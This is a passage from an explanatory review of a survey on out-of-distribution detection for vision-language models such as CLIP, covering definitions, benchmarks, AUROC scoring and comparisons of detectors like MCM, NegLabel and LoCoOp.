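# The survey of out-of-distribution detection in the vision-language model era by Atsuyuki Miyai, Ziwei Liu and colleagues

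## The survey and the five detection problems it sorts

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that an image classifier should reject. A classifier learns a fixed set of classes, so a food classifier given a selfie will label it as some kind of food unless a separate check stops it. Researchers call inputs that a classifier should handle in-distribution (ID) and those it should reject out-of-distribution (OOD).

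In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) review how out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and related tasks changed once researchers began using vision-language models (VLMs), which score how well an image matches a text. The most important VLM here is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Miyai and colleagues argue that CLIP requires a new definition of "out-of-distribution", based on the class names a user supplies. They also argue that open set recognition has merged into OOD detection, and that semantic anomaly detection and outlier detection now get little research attention. They think two demanding problems remain: OOD detection, and the kind of anomaly detection that looks for defects such as scratches on factory parts. They then review work on both problems with larger models such as GPT-4V, which take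 in images and text and answer in text.

The survey has thirteen authors, with Atsuyuki Miyai of the University of Tokyo listed first and Ziwei Liu of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore eleventh. Miyai and colleagues posted it on 31 July 2024 (the 2024 version) and revised it on 18 June 2025 for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (the 2025 version). The 2025 version adds an experiment and a longer count of published papers, and drops a section that defined new problem settings.

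Liu had already worked on much of what the survey covers. He co-wrote *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), which sorts five detection problems into a framework (the 2021 framework) that the newer survey revises. He is the corresponding author of *OpenOOD* by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), a shared codebase with 35 methods and nine benchmarks, and a co-author of its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024). He is also the last author of *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), which introduced CoOp, a prompt-learning method that several later detectors build on.

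Survey co-authors Miyai, Yifei Ming and Yixuan Li have similar ties, since they all helped create detectors that the survey treats as standard baselines. Their knowledge of the field makes the sorting well informed, but their involvement is also a reason to check their verdicts.

### Why a classifier needs to reject inputs

The survey's main example is a self-driving car. When the car meets a scene or an object that was not in its training data, the vision system should alert the driver and hand over control. Most classifiers cannot do this because their designers assume that test images will come from the same distribution as the training images, and so don't include a "none of these" answer. Researchers call this the closed-world assumption, and it does not hold on roads.

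The problem starts with softmax, the last step of a standard classifier, which turns the raw scores for the known classes into probabilities that sum to one. An unfamiliar object also gets these probabilities, and they may concentrate on a single class. Yang and colleagues trace the field to the observation that deep networks are often overconfident on inputs whose meaning lies outside their training data.

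A detector adds a score and a threshold: the system classifies an image that scores above the threshold and rejects one that scores below it. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, which researchers have used as a baseline since the field got its name in 2017. Many later detectors are post-hoc methods, meaning that they compute a better score from an existing classifier without retraining it. Whatever the score, the classifier has to stay accurate on the inputs that it accepts. (A car that hands over control at every junction would be safe in a sense, but nobody would want one.)

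### Four criteria for five problems

By 2021 researchers were working on this kind of rejection under five names, mostly without reading one another's work. Yang and colleagues used four criteria to sort the five problems. As an example, suppose a factory camera hangs over a conveyor belt that carries screws, nuts and washers.

The first criterion is the type of change the system has to detect. In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), changes but the distribution of labels, P(Y), does not. For example, the screw may be scratched or the lamp above the belt may have dimmed, but the correct label is still "screw". In a semantic shift, P(Y) changes because a new kind of object appears, such as a key. P(X) changes too, because a key looks different from a screw.

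Whether a system should detect a covariate shift or tolerate it depends on the task. A camera system that sorts parts into bins should still put a scratched screw with the other screws, but one that inspects quality should flag the scratch.

The second criterion is whether the ID data contain one class or several. The third is whether the system must classify each ID input or only accept it. The last is whether the system learns from one set of data and then evaluates new items (inductive learning), or has access to all the data from the start (transductive learning).

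| Problem | Shift to detect | ID classes | Must it classify ID inputs? | All data available at once? | At the conveyor belt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | Covariate | Treated as one whole | No | No | Flag a scratched screw |
| Semantic anomaly detection, or novelty detection | Semantic | One or several | No | No | Flag a key |
| Open set recognition | Semantic | Several | Yes | No | Sort the three parts, reject a key |
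| OOD detection | Semantic | Several | Yes | No | Sort the three parts, reject a key |
| Outlier detection | Either | Whatever the majority is | No | Yes | Find the odd photos in a finished archive |

Yang and colleagues insist that anomaly detection start from a clear definition of what is normal. Their example is a "not-hotdog detector", which treats hotdogs of every variety as normal and both steaks and cats as anomalies. In practice the setting is usually narrower, such as one product on one assembly line, where unrelated objects aren't expected to appear. MVTec-AD, the most popular academic benchmark for industrial inspection, has 15 categories of objects and surfaces. Its training images are all free of defects, so a detector has to learn what a good part looks like and infer from that what counts as a defect.

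Novelty detection is the same task as semantic anomaly detection, and the two differ mainly in attitude. People tend to expect errors or fraud when they look for anomalies, but they hope to learn from novelties, perhaps by later adding a "key" class to the system.

Benchmarks built on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show how similar some of these problems are. For novelty detection with one class, researchers train on a single digit and test whether the detector flags the other nine. With several classes, they train on six digits and treat the other four as new. Open set recognition can use the same split, but the system must also tell the six known digits apart. Outlier detection has no separate training stage. Researchers mix a small fraction of other digits into images of one digit and test whether the method finds them. In practice, people use outlier detection to clean datasets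 before training on them.

In OOD detection, by contrast, researchers traditionally use one whole dataset as ID and draw the OOD samples from other datasets, after checking that the classes do not overlap. A typical pairing uses CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, as ID and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, as OOD.

None of the four criteria separates open set recognition from OOD detection, but Yang and colleagues listed three other differences. The two fields build benchmarks differently. Open set recognition discourages extra training data, because its founders wanted theoretical guarantees about the risk from unknown inputs. OOD detection also covers a wider range of tasks, including those with images that carry several labels. Yang and colleagues still judged that the two fields were tackling the same problem, so the framework that Miyai and colleagues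 inherited already went partway toward the merger they later announced.

### How CLIP classifies an image

An ordinary classifier has one output for each class, and adding a class requires collecting labelled images and retraining. With CLIP, the user types the class names instead.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for texts. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a position in a shared space. Given a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the N matching pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is high when they point in nearly the same direction.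 Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so training compared each image with 32,767 wrong texts.

To classify, the user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and the text encoder computes an embedding wᵢ for each of the K names. The image encoder computes an embedding f for the photograph. The probability of class i is then

p(y = i | x) = exp(cos(wᵢ, f) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(wⱼ, f) / τ)

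where the sum runs over all K names and τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The prediction is the name with the highest value.

Suppose a photo of a screw on the conveyor belt has similarities of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 to the names "screw", "nut" and "washer". At a temperature of 0.01, the lowest that Radford and colleagues allowed in training, "screw" gets a probability of 99.7%. A photo of a key might have similarities of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19. All three names are poor matches, but "screw" still gets 67% because the three probabilities have to sum to one. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, illustrate the same failure with a tree that CLIP labels as a bird.

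So CLIP needs a rejection step as much as older classifiers do. Ming and colleagues built a simple one, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM). They use the largest softmax value, at a temperature of 1, as the score and choose the threshold so that a high share of ID images, such as 95%, passes.

The wording of the class names matters because they are the only description of the classes that the model is given. "Nut" might mean hardware or food. Radford and colleagues found the same ambiguity in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which includes both the crane that lifts and the crane that flies. Using the template instead of the bare name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Their best model reached 76.2% there, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. It was much weaker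 on satellite images, tumour detection and counting objects.

### Zero-shot and few-shot use

Zero-shot use means classifying images from class names alone. In OOD detection, Miyai and colleagues apply the term to any method that uses no ID images in training or when it runs, even if it trains on an unrelated dataset. "Zero" therefore refers only to images gathered for the task at hand, so a method can be zero-shot even though CLIP's 400 million training pairs very likely included many pictures of screws.

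Few-shot methods use a handful of labelled ID images, typically one to sixteen per class. Most train on these images, but methods that only keep them for comparison also count as few-shot. In anomaly detection, zero-shot means using no images from the target dataset, and few-shot means using a few images of normal items.

CoOp uses a few labelled images per class to improve CLIP's prompts. Zhou and colleagues noticed that small changes of wording could move accuracy by several points, and that finding good wording by hand took a lot of time. They replaced the words around the class name with vectors and trained these to reduce classification errors on the labelled images, keeping CLIP itself frozen. With sixteen images per class, the average gain over hand-written prompts across 11 datasets was about 15 percentage points, and on one set of satellite images it was more than 45. CoOp does not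 address rejection on its own. LoCoOp, which Miyai and three colleagues published in 2023, does so by using regions of the training images that do not show the ID object as examples of what to reject.

### How to read an AUROC

Most results in this field are reported as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs that a detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Yang and colleagues explain in the OpenOOD paper that the area is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input. A detector that guesses gets 50%, and one that ranks every ID input above every OOD input gets 100%.

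Suppose three screws score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two keys score 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each screw with each key gives six pairs. The screw scores higher in all but one of them (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

A detector with a good AUROC can still accept many OOD inputs once a threshold is set. In the factory example, keeping all three screws requires a threshold no higher than 0.6, which lets through one of the two keys. Many authors therefore also report the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when the threshold lets 95% of ID inputs pass. When Ming and colleagues tested MCM with 100 ImageNet classes as ID, its average AUROC was 94.48%, but at the 95% setting it accepted almost a third of the OOD images.

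## How the survey redefines out-of-distribution

Before CLIP, researchers usually defined OOD inputs by reference to a classifier's training. Miyai and colleagues begin with two such definitions. In the common one, an input is OOD if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The looser one, from the 2021 framework, covers any input to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

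Both work well for an ordinary classifier. A network trained only on screws, nuts and washers has had no examples of keys, can't classify one and should reject it. But CLIP's training data very likely include keys, and it can distinguish a key from a screw once a user types both names. If "OOD" meant "unlike the training data", hardly any everyday photograph would be OOD for CLIP, and the system above the conveyor belt would have no reason to reject the key.

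Miyai and colleagues therefore define an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the class names the user supplied, regardless of CLIP's pretraining data or its ability to generalise. Formally, the names make up a set Y_ID, and the detector has to find images whose labels come from a different distribution, P(Y_OOD) ≠ P(Y_ID), while still classifying the images that do belong to a name on the list.

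Ming and colleagues had already written in 2022 that OOD depends on the classes of the task and not on the pretraining data, and Miyai and colleagues credit them for this definition. It departs only partly from the 2021 framework, which already required OOD detectors to find semantic shift. That framework's phrase "does not want to generalize" also allowed for the user's purposes, and Miyai and colleagues keep that half of the phrase and drop "cannot". In practice, a CLIP user can now change the ID classes at any time by typing different ones, whereas the training set used to fix them.

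Changes of appearance don't count under this definition. A dog in fog, or in a pencil sketch, still belongs to the name "dog", so it stays ID even if it looks nothing like a typical photograph. Some newer benchmarks test this directly by mixing corrupted and restyled images into the ID set, where the detector has to accept them. (Anomaly detection, which often looks for changes of appearance, keeps its old definition.)

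If out-of-distribution (OOD) is defined by class names, unclear names make the definition unclear. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) point out in *ICONIC-444* that the usual OOD images for ImageNet include hayfields, although "hay" is an ImageNet class, and that aeroplanes appear in pictures of the sky. A detector that correctly accepts such an image as in-distribution is scored as wrong.

### Scoring a fox

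MCM, the detector by Ming and colleagues, fits the definition closely, since the class names are all it knows about the ID classes. Its score for an image x is the largest softmax value, where sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the image and class name i:

S(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

Suppose a user types "cat", "dog" and "horse", leaves the temperature τ at 1 and sets the threshold at 0.35. (All numbers here are invented.) A photo of a fox has similarities of 0.24, 0.27 and 0.21 to the three names. Its best match is "dog", with a score of 0.343, so the detector rejects it. A photo of a dog has similarities of 0.22, 0.31 and 0.20, so it scores 0.356 and passes.

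The two scores are close because a temperature of 1 flattens the probabilities. With three names, the score is at least 1/3, and cosine similarities this close together raise it only slightly above that.

A threshold on the highest similarity alone can fail to separate in-distribution images from OOD ones. A badly lit photo of a dog might have similarities of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.14. Its highest similarity, 0.25, is below the fox's 0.27, so any threshold that accepted the dog would also accept the fox. The MCM score ranks them correctly, at 0.357 for the dog and 0.343 for the fox, because it depends on how far the best match stands out from the rest. Ming and colleagues observed that OOD images tend to match all the names about equally well. They proved that, if this holds, softmax at a high enough temperature accepts no more OOD images than the raw similarity does. In ordinary classifiers, softmax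 tends to have the opposite effect, because training has already pushed the scores apart and softmax exaggerates the model's confidence.

Now the user adds "fox" to the list. The fox photo becomes ID, though neither the photo nor CLIP has changed. If the photo's similarity to "fox" is 0.32, that name becomes the best match, but the score is only 0.265 because four names share the probability and the lowest possible score has dropped to 1/4. If the dog photo has a similarity of 0.25 to "fox", its score falls to 0.267. The old threshold of 0.35 would reject both photos, so the user has to set a new one, perhaps 0.26.

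This is awkward for a zero-shot method because computing the score requires only class names, but checking that a threshold keeps, say, 95% of ID images requires some ID images. AUROC does not reflect this difficulty because it requires no threshold.

### Where pretraining still matters

CLIP's training data matter a great deal to whether it can detect an OOD image, even though they may be irrelevant to whether the image is OOD. Krumpl and colleagues provide a good test because they gave CLIP images that are probably unlike anything in its training data. They photographed more than 3.1 million small objects, mostly foods, falling past the camera of a prototype industrial sorting machine. The dataset has 444 classes, including 12 varieties of wheat.

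For CLIP they picked one of the simpler tasks, with seven almond-related ID classes. The OOD images came in four groups:

- other foods
- non-food objects such as glass and stones
- unrelated photographs from public datasets
- synthetic images such as noise and plain colours

With standard prompts, CLIP put 20.34% of the almond images in the right class. That is close to guessing, since a network trained on the same images with the almonds painted over reached 18.81% in a separate check. Better prompts and class descriptions raised CLIP's accuracy to 34.70%. GalLoP, a few-shot method that trains CLIP's prompts, reached 78.45% with 16 training images, compared with 95.53% for a small ResNet trained on the full set.

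Detection was even worse, with MCM's AUROC at 43.7% on other foods, 37.5% on non-food objects, 22.9% on unrelated photographs and 9.6% on synthetic images. All four are below chance, so MCM usually gave the OOD image the higher score. This is probably because CLIP represents the seven names almost identically. An almond image would then match all of them about equally well, and MCM uses that flat pattern as a sign that an image is OOD.

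GalLoP did better, with an average AUROC of 75.6%. Most specialised detectors scored higher still. On a small network that Krumpl and colleagues trained from scratch on the almonds, GRAM, a method that uses the network's intermediate layers, averaged 96.5%, while the softmax baseline averaged 66.6%.

Krumpl and colleagues call their images "firmly OOD for CLIP", using OOD in the older sense of far from the pretraining data. In the survey's sense, the almonds are ID because the user typed their names. Someone running the machine would want to know both that it should reject a shard of glass and that CLIP can't recognise an almond, but the survey's definition covers only the first. A user therefore has to check CLIP's accuracy on the ID classes before trusting it to reject anything else.

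In another experiment, they compared a small network trained from scratch on the almonds with one of the same design that was first pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining raised the softmax baseline's AUROC on unrelated photographs from 57.5% to 93.9%. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that part of this gain comes from overlap, since some of those photographs are from ImageNet's test set. Pretraining did not help every detector. At the threshold that keeps 95% of the almonds, GRAM accepted about 22% of the non-food objects without pretraining and 40% with it.

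These results cover one task, one size of CLIP and three CLIP-based detectors, in a domain that is rare on the internet. They are evidence against taking "unrelated to pretraining" to mean that a CLIP detector will work on any list of names, but not against the definition itself or CLIP's performance on everyday photographs.

### Has open set recognition merged into OOD detection?

If a list of class names defines what is OOD, OOD detection differs little from open set recognition. Miyai and colleagues argue that the two had differed mainly in their benchmarks, with open set researchers splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes and OOD researchers taking their unknowns from other datasets.

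Work on CLIP now uses both designs. Ming and colleagues built ImageNet-10, which mimics the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in high resolution, and ImageNet-20, whose 20 classes are close in meaning to those ten, so a detector might have to accept dogs and reject wolves. A later benchmark, ImageNet-X, splits 1,000 ImageNet classes in half within the same broader categories. Miyai and colleagues call this kind of test hard OOD, meaning the rejected images come from held-out classes of the ID dataset, and they treat open set recognition as hard OOD detection. When the rejected images come from other datasets, they call the test near OOD if the classes are similar in meaning to the ID classes and far OOD if they are distant.

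Miyai, Liu and colleagues do not discuss the older open-set rule against extra training data. Using CLIP breaks that rule, since its pretraining probably covered most of the "unknown" classes. So anyone who does open set recognition with CLIP gives up the theoretical guarantees that the field's founders wanted.

#### The same definition from the other side

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) provide the best support for the merger, though they still use the older name. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, they test the common belief that models trained on most of the internet no longer have an open-set problem. They argue that such a model still compares each image with a finite list of names, which they call the query set, and that the problem arises whenever an object is missing from that list. This matches the survey's definition, and their paper is the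 only open-set paper that the survey's 2025 version counts for the VLM era.

They ran 50,000 ImageNet images through each classifier twice, first with all 1,000 class names on the list and then with the image's true name removed, so every answer in the second run was wrong. They then checked whether the model's confidence could separate these errors from the correct answers in the first run. This is hard because removing one breed of dog leaves many other breeds on the list.

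The table gives their results for six classifiers, using the softmax score (or the sigmoid score for SigLIP, which does not use softmax). The last column gives the share of accepted answers that were correct when the threshold is set to keep 95% of the correct answers.

| Classifier | Accuracy with the full list | AUROC | Correct share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 79.7% | 46.2% |
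| ALIGN | 65.2% | 81.0% | 48.1% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 79.0% | 46.0% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 82.8% | 52.8% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 81.0% | 52.1% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 83.9% | 54.7% |

This threshold lets through about 34,000 of CLIP's 50,000 wrong answers. At a stricter threshold, where 95% of accepted answers are correct, no classifier kept more than 11.1% of its correct answers. The results in the last column are so poor partly because half of all the trials involved a missing name. Where unknown objects are rare, a larger share of the accepted answers would be correct. The AUROC figures don't depend on that mix, and they are also well below perfect.

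Raw cosine similarity did worse than softmax wherever Miller and colleagues could compare the two (for CLIP, 72.2% AUROC against 79.7%), as one would expect from Ming and colleagues' argument.

Miller and colleagues also tested seven object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label each box. They used 4,952 photographs from COCO, a dataset with 80 classes. In the open-set run, they removed the names of all labelled objects in each image from the list of classes given to the detector. The detectors produced roughly 20 to 300 wrong boxes per photograph. Most of the detectors already had a "background" option for things not on the list. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct boxes, only 5.9% to 21.9% of the accepted boxes were correct.

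These results are for models available in 2024, and stronger ones may well do better. Among the six classifiers, those with higher accuracy on the full list also tended to separate out the errors better. The object detectors showed no such pattern. ViLD scored highest on the ordinary task but was the worst at separating its errors from its correct boxes.

#### Why a longer list did not help

Adding more class names does not solve the problem of missing names. Miller and colleagues tried this by drawing extra classes from WordNet, a large database of English words arranged by meaning. They chose words related to the ImageNet classes, but not too closely. As the list grew, the classifiers got worse both at naming known objects and at separating out unknown ones. Each new name is another wrong answer the model can choose for an image it used to get right.

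They also added nonsense words such as "braxl" and counted an image as unknown if it was closest to one of these. With 2,500 nonsense words, ImageBind's wrong answers fell from 50,000 to 22,872, but its accuracy on known classes dropped from 76.8% to 68.4%. On some models, the nonsense words mostly removed errors that already had low confidence, which a threshold could have removed.

OOD researchers make the same kind of addition, which Miyai and colleagues call an OOD prompt. The survey lists methods that choose these prompts more carefully, for example by picking real words far in meaning from the ID names or by asking a language model for suggestions. Adding "fox" as a class name makes foxes ID, while adding it as an OOD prompt helps the system reject them. CLIP computes the same embedding for the word in both cases, and only the user's intention differs.

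#### Shared methods, separate tests

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained ordinary classifiers on small images and tested methods from each field on the benchmarks of both. Methods that did well on one field's benchmarks tended to do well on the other's. The maximum logit score, an open-set recognition method that uses the classifier's highest raw output, averaged an AUROC of 94.4% on the OOD benchmarks and 90.3% on the open-set ones. The energy score, from OOD detection, got 94.5% and 90.3%.

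This supports the merger, but less strongly for the models the survey is about. Wang and colleagues also plotted three versions of CLIP against the trend. The version in which they trained only a simple classifier on top of CLIP's image features fitted the trend, but zero-shot CLIP and fully fine-tuned CLIP did not. The correlation is well established for older classifiers but less certain for CLIP as most people use it.

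Wang and colleagues also reached a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with completely merging open set recognition and OOD detection. They proposed a larger benchmark that tests new classes and changes in appearance separately. Their example is a car whose vision system has learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle is a new class, which open set recognition should catch. At night the classes are familiar, but the system is likely to perform worse and should detect that something has changed. They assign this second task to OOD detection. In their view, the usual OOD benchmarks mix the two problems, since a photograph from another dataset often differs from the ID images in both class and style.

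The disagreement is mostly about what to call OOD detection. Under the survey's definition, a car at night still fits the class name "car", so detecting the darkness is not part of the task. This makes OOD detection the same problem as open set recognition and justifies merging the two. But the car's designers still need a way to detect nightfall, and a detector that only compares images with class names isn't built to do that.

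A method that does well on one benchmark can also do poorly on another. Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier on extra images of things to reject, averaged about 98.6% on the small OOD benchmarks of Wang and colleagues. On the new-class half of their larger benchmark it reached 80.8%, below the 84.1% of ordinary training. They traced the difference to the extra images, which resembled the OOD test images in the small benchmarks but not in the large one. A high score on far OOD is therefore weak evidence that a detector can reject images from classes similar to the known ones, such as a wolf when "dog" is a known class.

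## Which problems the survey calls quiet and which it calls open

Miyai and colleagues judged how active the five fields are by counting papers. They went through the websites of leading venues, such as the conferences CVPR and NeurIPS, and picked out by hand the papers that apply a VLM to one of the five problems. The count starts in 2021, the year CLIP appeared, and the 2025 version extends it to April 2025. Adding up the entries gives these totals:

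| Problem | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | 6 | 21 |
| Semantic anomaly or novelty detection | 2 | 3 |
| Open set recognition | 0 | 1 |
| OOD detection | 13 | 26 |
| Outlier detection | 1 | 1 |

Two papers appear under both kinds of anomaly detection, so the 2025 version lists 50 different papers. All but three of them deal with OOD detection or sensory anomaly detection.

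The count covers only VLM papers about still images, so a field whose researchers prefer other models would look inactive. Without figures from before CLIP, it also can't show that a field shrank. Some entries depend on judgement. For example, Miyai and colleagues left out papers that use "open-set" in connection with domain generalisation, the study of classifiers that work on new image styles. But a few misplaced papers would not eliminate a gap of 26 to 1.

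The gap is harder to interpret, because researchers may have solved a quiet field's problem, continued working on it under another name, or dropped it.

### Why three fields went quiet

For semantic anomaly detection with a single normal class, Miyai and colleagues think the benchmarks are saturated. Scores on the usual datasets, CIFAR and ImageNet-30, had already reached about 99% in a 2022 paper, the only one of the three papers counted that focuses on this problem. They add that harder datasets with finer distinctions between classes could revive the field. So CLIP does well on the existing tests, but the problem may not be solved.

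Miyai, Liu and colleagues say the problem with several normal classes is quiet because it suits CLIP badly. The common approach lumps all the normal classes together, which wastes CLIP's ability to tell them apart. This poor fit doesn't make the problem any easier, but it may not matter much in practice, because someone who only wants to know whether an object is a screw, nut or washer can run an OOD detector and ignore the class it predicts.

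Research on open set recognition mostly continued under another name, as the previous section described. Miyai and colleagues argue that outlier detection, by contrast, is needed less because adapting CLIP takes only a few images, which leaves fewer large unlabelled datasets to clean. The one outlier detection paper they count fine-tunes CLIP on unlabelled images that include some OOD ones, and they think this setting could revive the field.

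The need for cleaning may also have moved to the pretraining data. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, a rival survey by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), warns that blurry images and mismatched captions in web data could distort what CLIP learns and weaken its OOD detection.

### Eight detectors on easy and hard tests

OOD detection has its own saturated benchmarks. The 2025 version includes an experiment that compares eight CLIP-based detectors on far, near and hard OOD, and the results change a lot with the difficulty of the test. Five of the detectors show the main differences in approach:

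- **MCM** uses only the ID class names.
- **NegLabel** adds many words that are far in meaning from those names, and checks how much of the probability goes to the ID names.
- **CLIPN** adds a second text encoder, trained on a large set of captioned images to represent "no".
- **CoOp** trains its prompts on a few ID images, purely to classify them better.
- **LoCoOp** also trains them to reject the background of those images.

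NegLabel reached an AUROC of 94.15% on far OOD but only 72.15% on ImageNet-X, one of the hard OOD tests. The way it picks negative words probably explains much of this gap. If "dalmatian" is an ID class, "Great Pyrenees" is too close in meaning to make a good negative word, so a photo of a Great Pyrenees tends to match the names of other dogs.

LoCoOp beat CoOp on far OOD, 93.02% to 91.16%, but lost on near OOD, 69.11% to 76.46%. No method exceeded 80.94% on near OOD or 77.08% on ImageNet-X. ImageNet-20, an older, hard test with far fewer classes, was almost saturated.

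CoOp and LoCoOp were trained on 16 images per class, while ID-like Prompt, which takes more resources to train, was trained on only one. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence against the method.

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced ImageNet-X and ran a similar comparison. This isn't an independent check, since the two papers share authors and Miyai and colleagues thank Noda for help with the experiments. The table gives some of their AUROC results, in per cent, with the best method on ImageNet-X first:

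| Method | Far | Near | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegPrompt | 92.73 | 76.91 | 80.95 | 75.14 | 57.62 | 56.33 |
| CLIPN | 93.76 | 82.51 | 77.08 | 69.81 | 61.60 | 55.89 |
| CoOp | 92.38 | 67.54 | 76.63 | 69.41 | 71.35 | 56.44 |
| MCM | 90.52 | 63.72 | 74.32 | 68.83 | 76.42 | 52.80 |
| LoCoOp | 93.49 | 67.77 | 73.74 | 68.40 | 65.50 | 55.99 |
| NegLabel | 94.83 | 70.44 | 72.15 | 68.50 | 78.74 | 53.73 |

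CoOp's large lead over LoCoOp on near OOD disappears here, although both experiments used the same near-OOD datasets. The difference may come from the scoring, since Noda and colleagues pooled the datasets into one and scored LoCoOp with GL-MCM, a version of MCM that also scores parts of the image. CoOp still does better on ImageNet-X. It seems safe to conclude that LoCoOp's advantage on far OOD does not carry over to similar classes, but the results don't establish that LoCoOp is much worse on near OOD.

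### Hard and full-spectrum detection

Miyai and colleagues put hard OOD detection first on their list of open problems for VLMs, because many detectors had been developed mainly on far OOD. To build ImageNet-X, a larger test, Noda and colleagues grouped the 1,000 ImageNet classes under 558 parent classes from WordNet, split the classes under each parent, and balanced the result into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes. At least 116 of the parents must have only one class, since otherwise the total would exceed 1,000. Some OOD classes may therefore have no close relative among the ID classes, so an even harder split is possible.

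The best result on ImageNet-X is from NegPrompt, which the survey's own experiment didn't include. NegPrompt learns negative prompts from ID images because writing "not a photo of a dog" doesn't work well. Its score of 80.95% is almost four points above the best in that experiment, but it ranks nearly one in five pairs of ID and OOD images in the wrong order.

Full-spectrum detection means rejecting new classes while still accepting familiar ones that look different, such as a sketch of a dog. Earlier full-spectrum tests changed the appearance of only the ID images. The 2024 version defined a harder setting called hard full-spectrum detection. Its OOD images come from held-out classes and include the same changes of appearance, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting every sketch.

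The 2025 version drops that definition, but Noda and colleagues built benchmarks for the same problem. ImageNet-FS-X applies the ImageNet-X split to three variants of ImageNet, which include artistic renditions and corrupted images. All nine methods they tested scored 3.7 to 7.3 points lower than on ImageNet-X. Noda and colleagues suggest that few-shot methods lose more because training makes them depend on how the training images look. The evidence is weak, because few-shot methods lost 5.9 points on average and zero-shot methods 5.3, and CLIPN, a zero-shot method, lost the most.

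*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more positive result for changes of appearance. Detectors with ID and OOD prompts handle common image noise well but are very sensitive to how the prompts are worded. The two results are compatible, since a painting of a dog differs from a photo by much more than noise.

Noda and colleagues also tested real-world images from wildlife cameras (iWildCam) and satellites (FMoW). The methods rank very differently on iWildCam than on ImageNet-X, and NegPrompt drops from first place to last. On one iWildCam test, training LoCoOp on 16 images per class raised classification accuracy from 7.6% to 45.4%, but it detected OOD images less well than untrained MCM. The OOD images include empty frames, so this is not purely a test of telling species apart. On the satellite images, every method scored close to chance,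 between 51% and 57%.

### Post-hoc methods and the "wrong question"

Miyai and colleagues also want more post-hoc methods for CLIP, meaning scores like MCM that need neither retraining nor OOD prompts. Researchers have neglected them because they often perform worse than methods that use OOD prompts. But other methods can reuse these scores, as LoCoOp does, so a better score could improve many detectors at once.

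Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores can't fix the usual post-hoc approach. They criticise two families of methods that use classifiers trained only on ID classes.

The first family measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. A classifier only has to learn features that separate its own classes from each other, and these may not separate them from other classes. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the AUROC for a standard distance score was 53.7%.

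To estimate how much error is unavoidable, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, though a real detector would not have both. Even with a very large image model, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a test with OOD classes similar to ImageNet's. They call this error irreducible, though a non-linear classifier might reduce it.

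The second family uses the classifier's uncertainty. Li, Lu and colleagues object that a model can be unsure which ID label fits a clearly ID image, or confident about an image that fits no ID label. Many ImageNet photos show objects from several classes, and uncertainty scores separated these from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks.

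Their experiments include image encoders trained with CLIP, but not scores such as MCM that compare an image with text. The criticism of features applies less to CLIP on everyday photographs, because training on captioned images probably taught it to distinguish a cat from a dog, even if the user only types "cat". The criticism applies more where CLIP has learned little, as with the almonds that Krumpl and colleagues photographed.

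The criticism of uncertainty applies to MCM. In the earlier example with the names "cat", "dog" and "horse" and a threshold of 0.35, a photo of a cat and a dog together might have similarities of 0.28, 0.29 and 0.20. It matches two ID names very well, but they split the probability, so its MCM score is only 0.344. MCM rejects the photo, with a score almost the same as the fox's 0.343.

NegLabel avoids this particular mistake by adding up the probability of all the ID names:

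S(x) = Σ_ID exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σ_(ID and negative) exp(sᵢ / τ)

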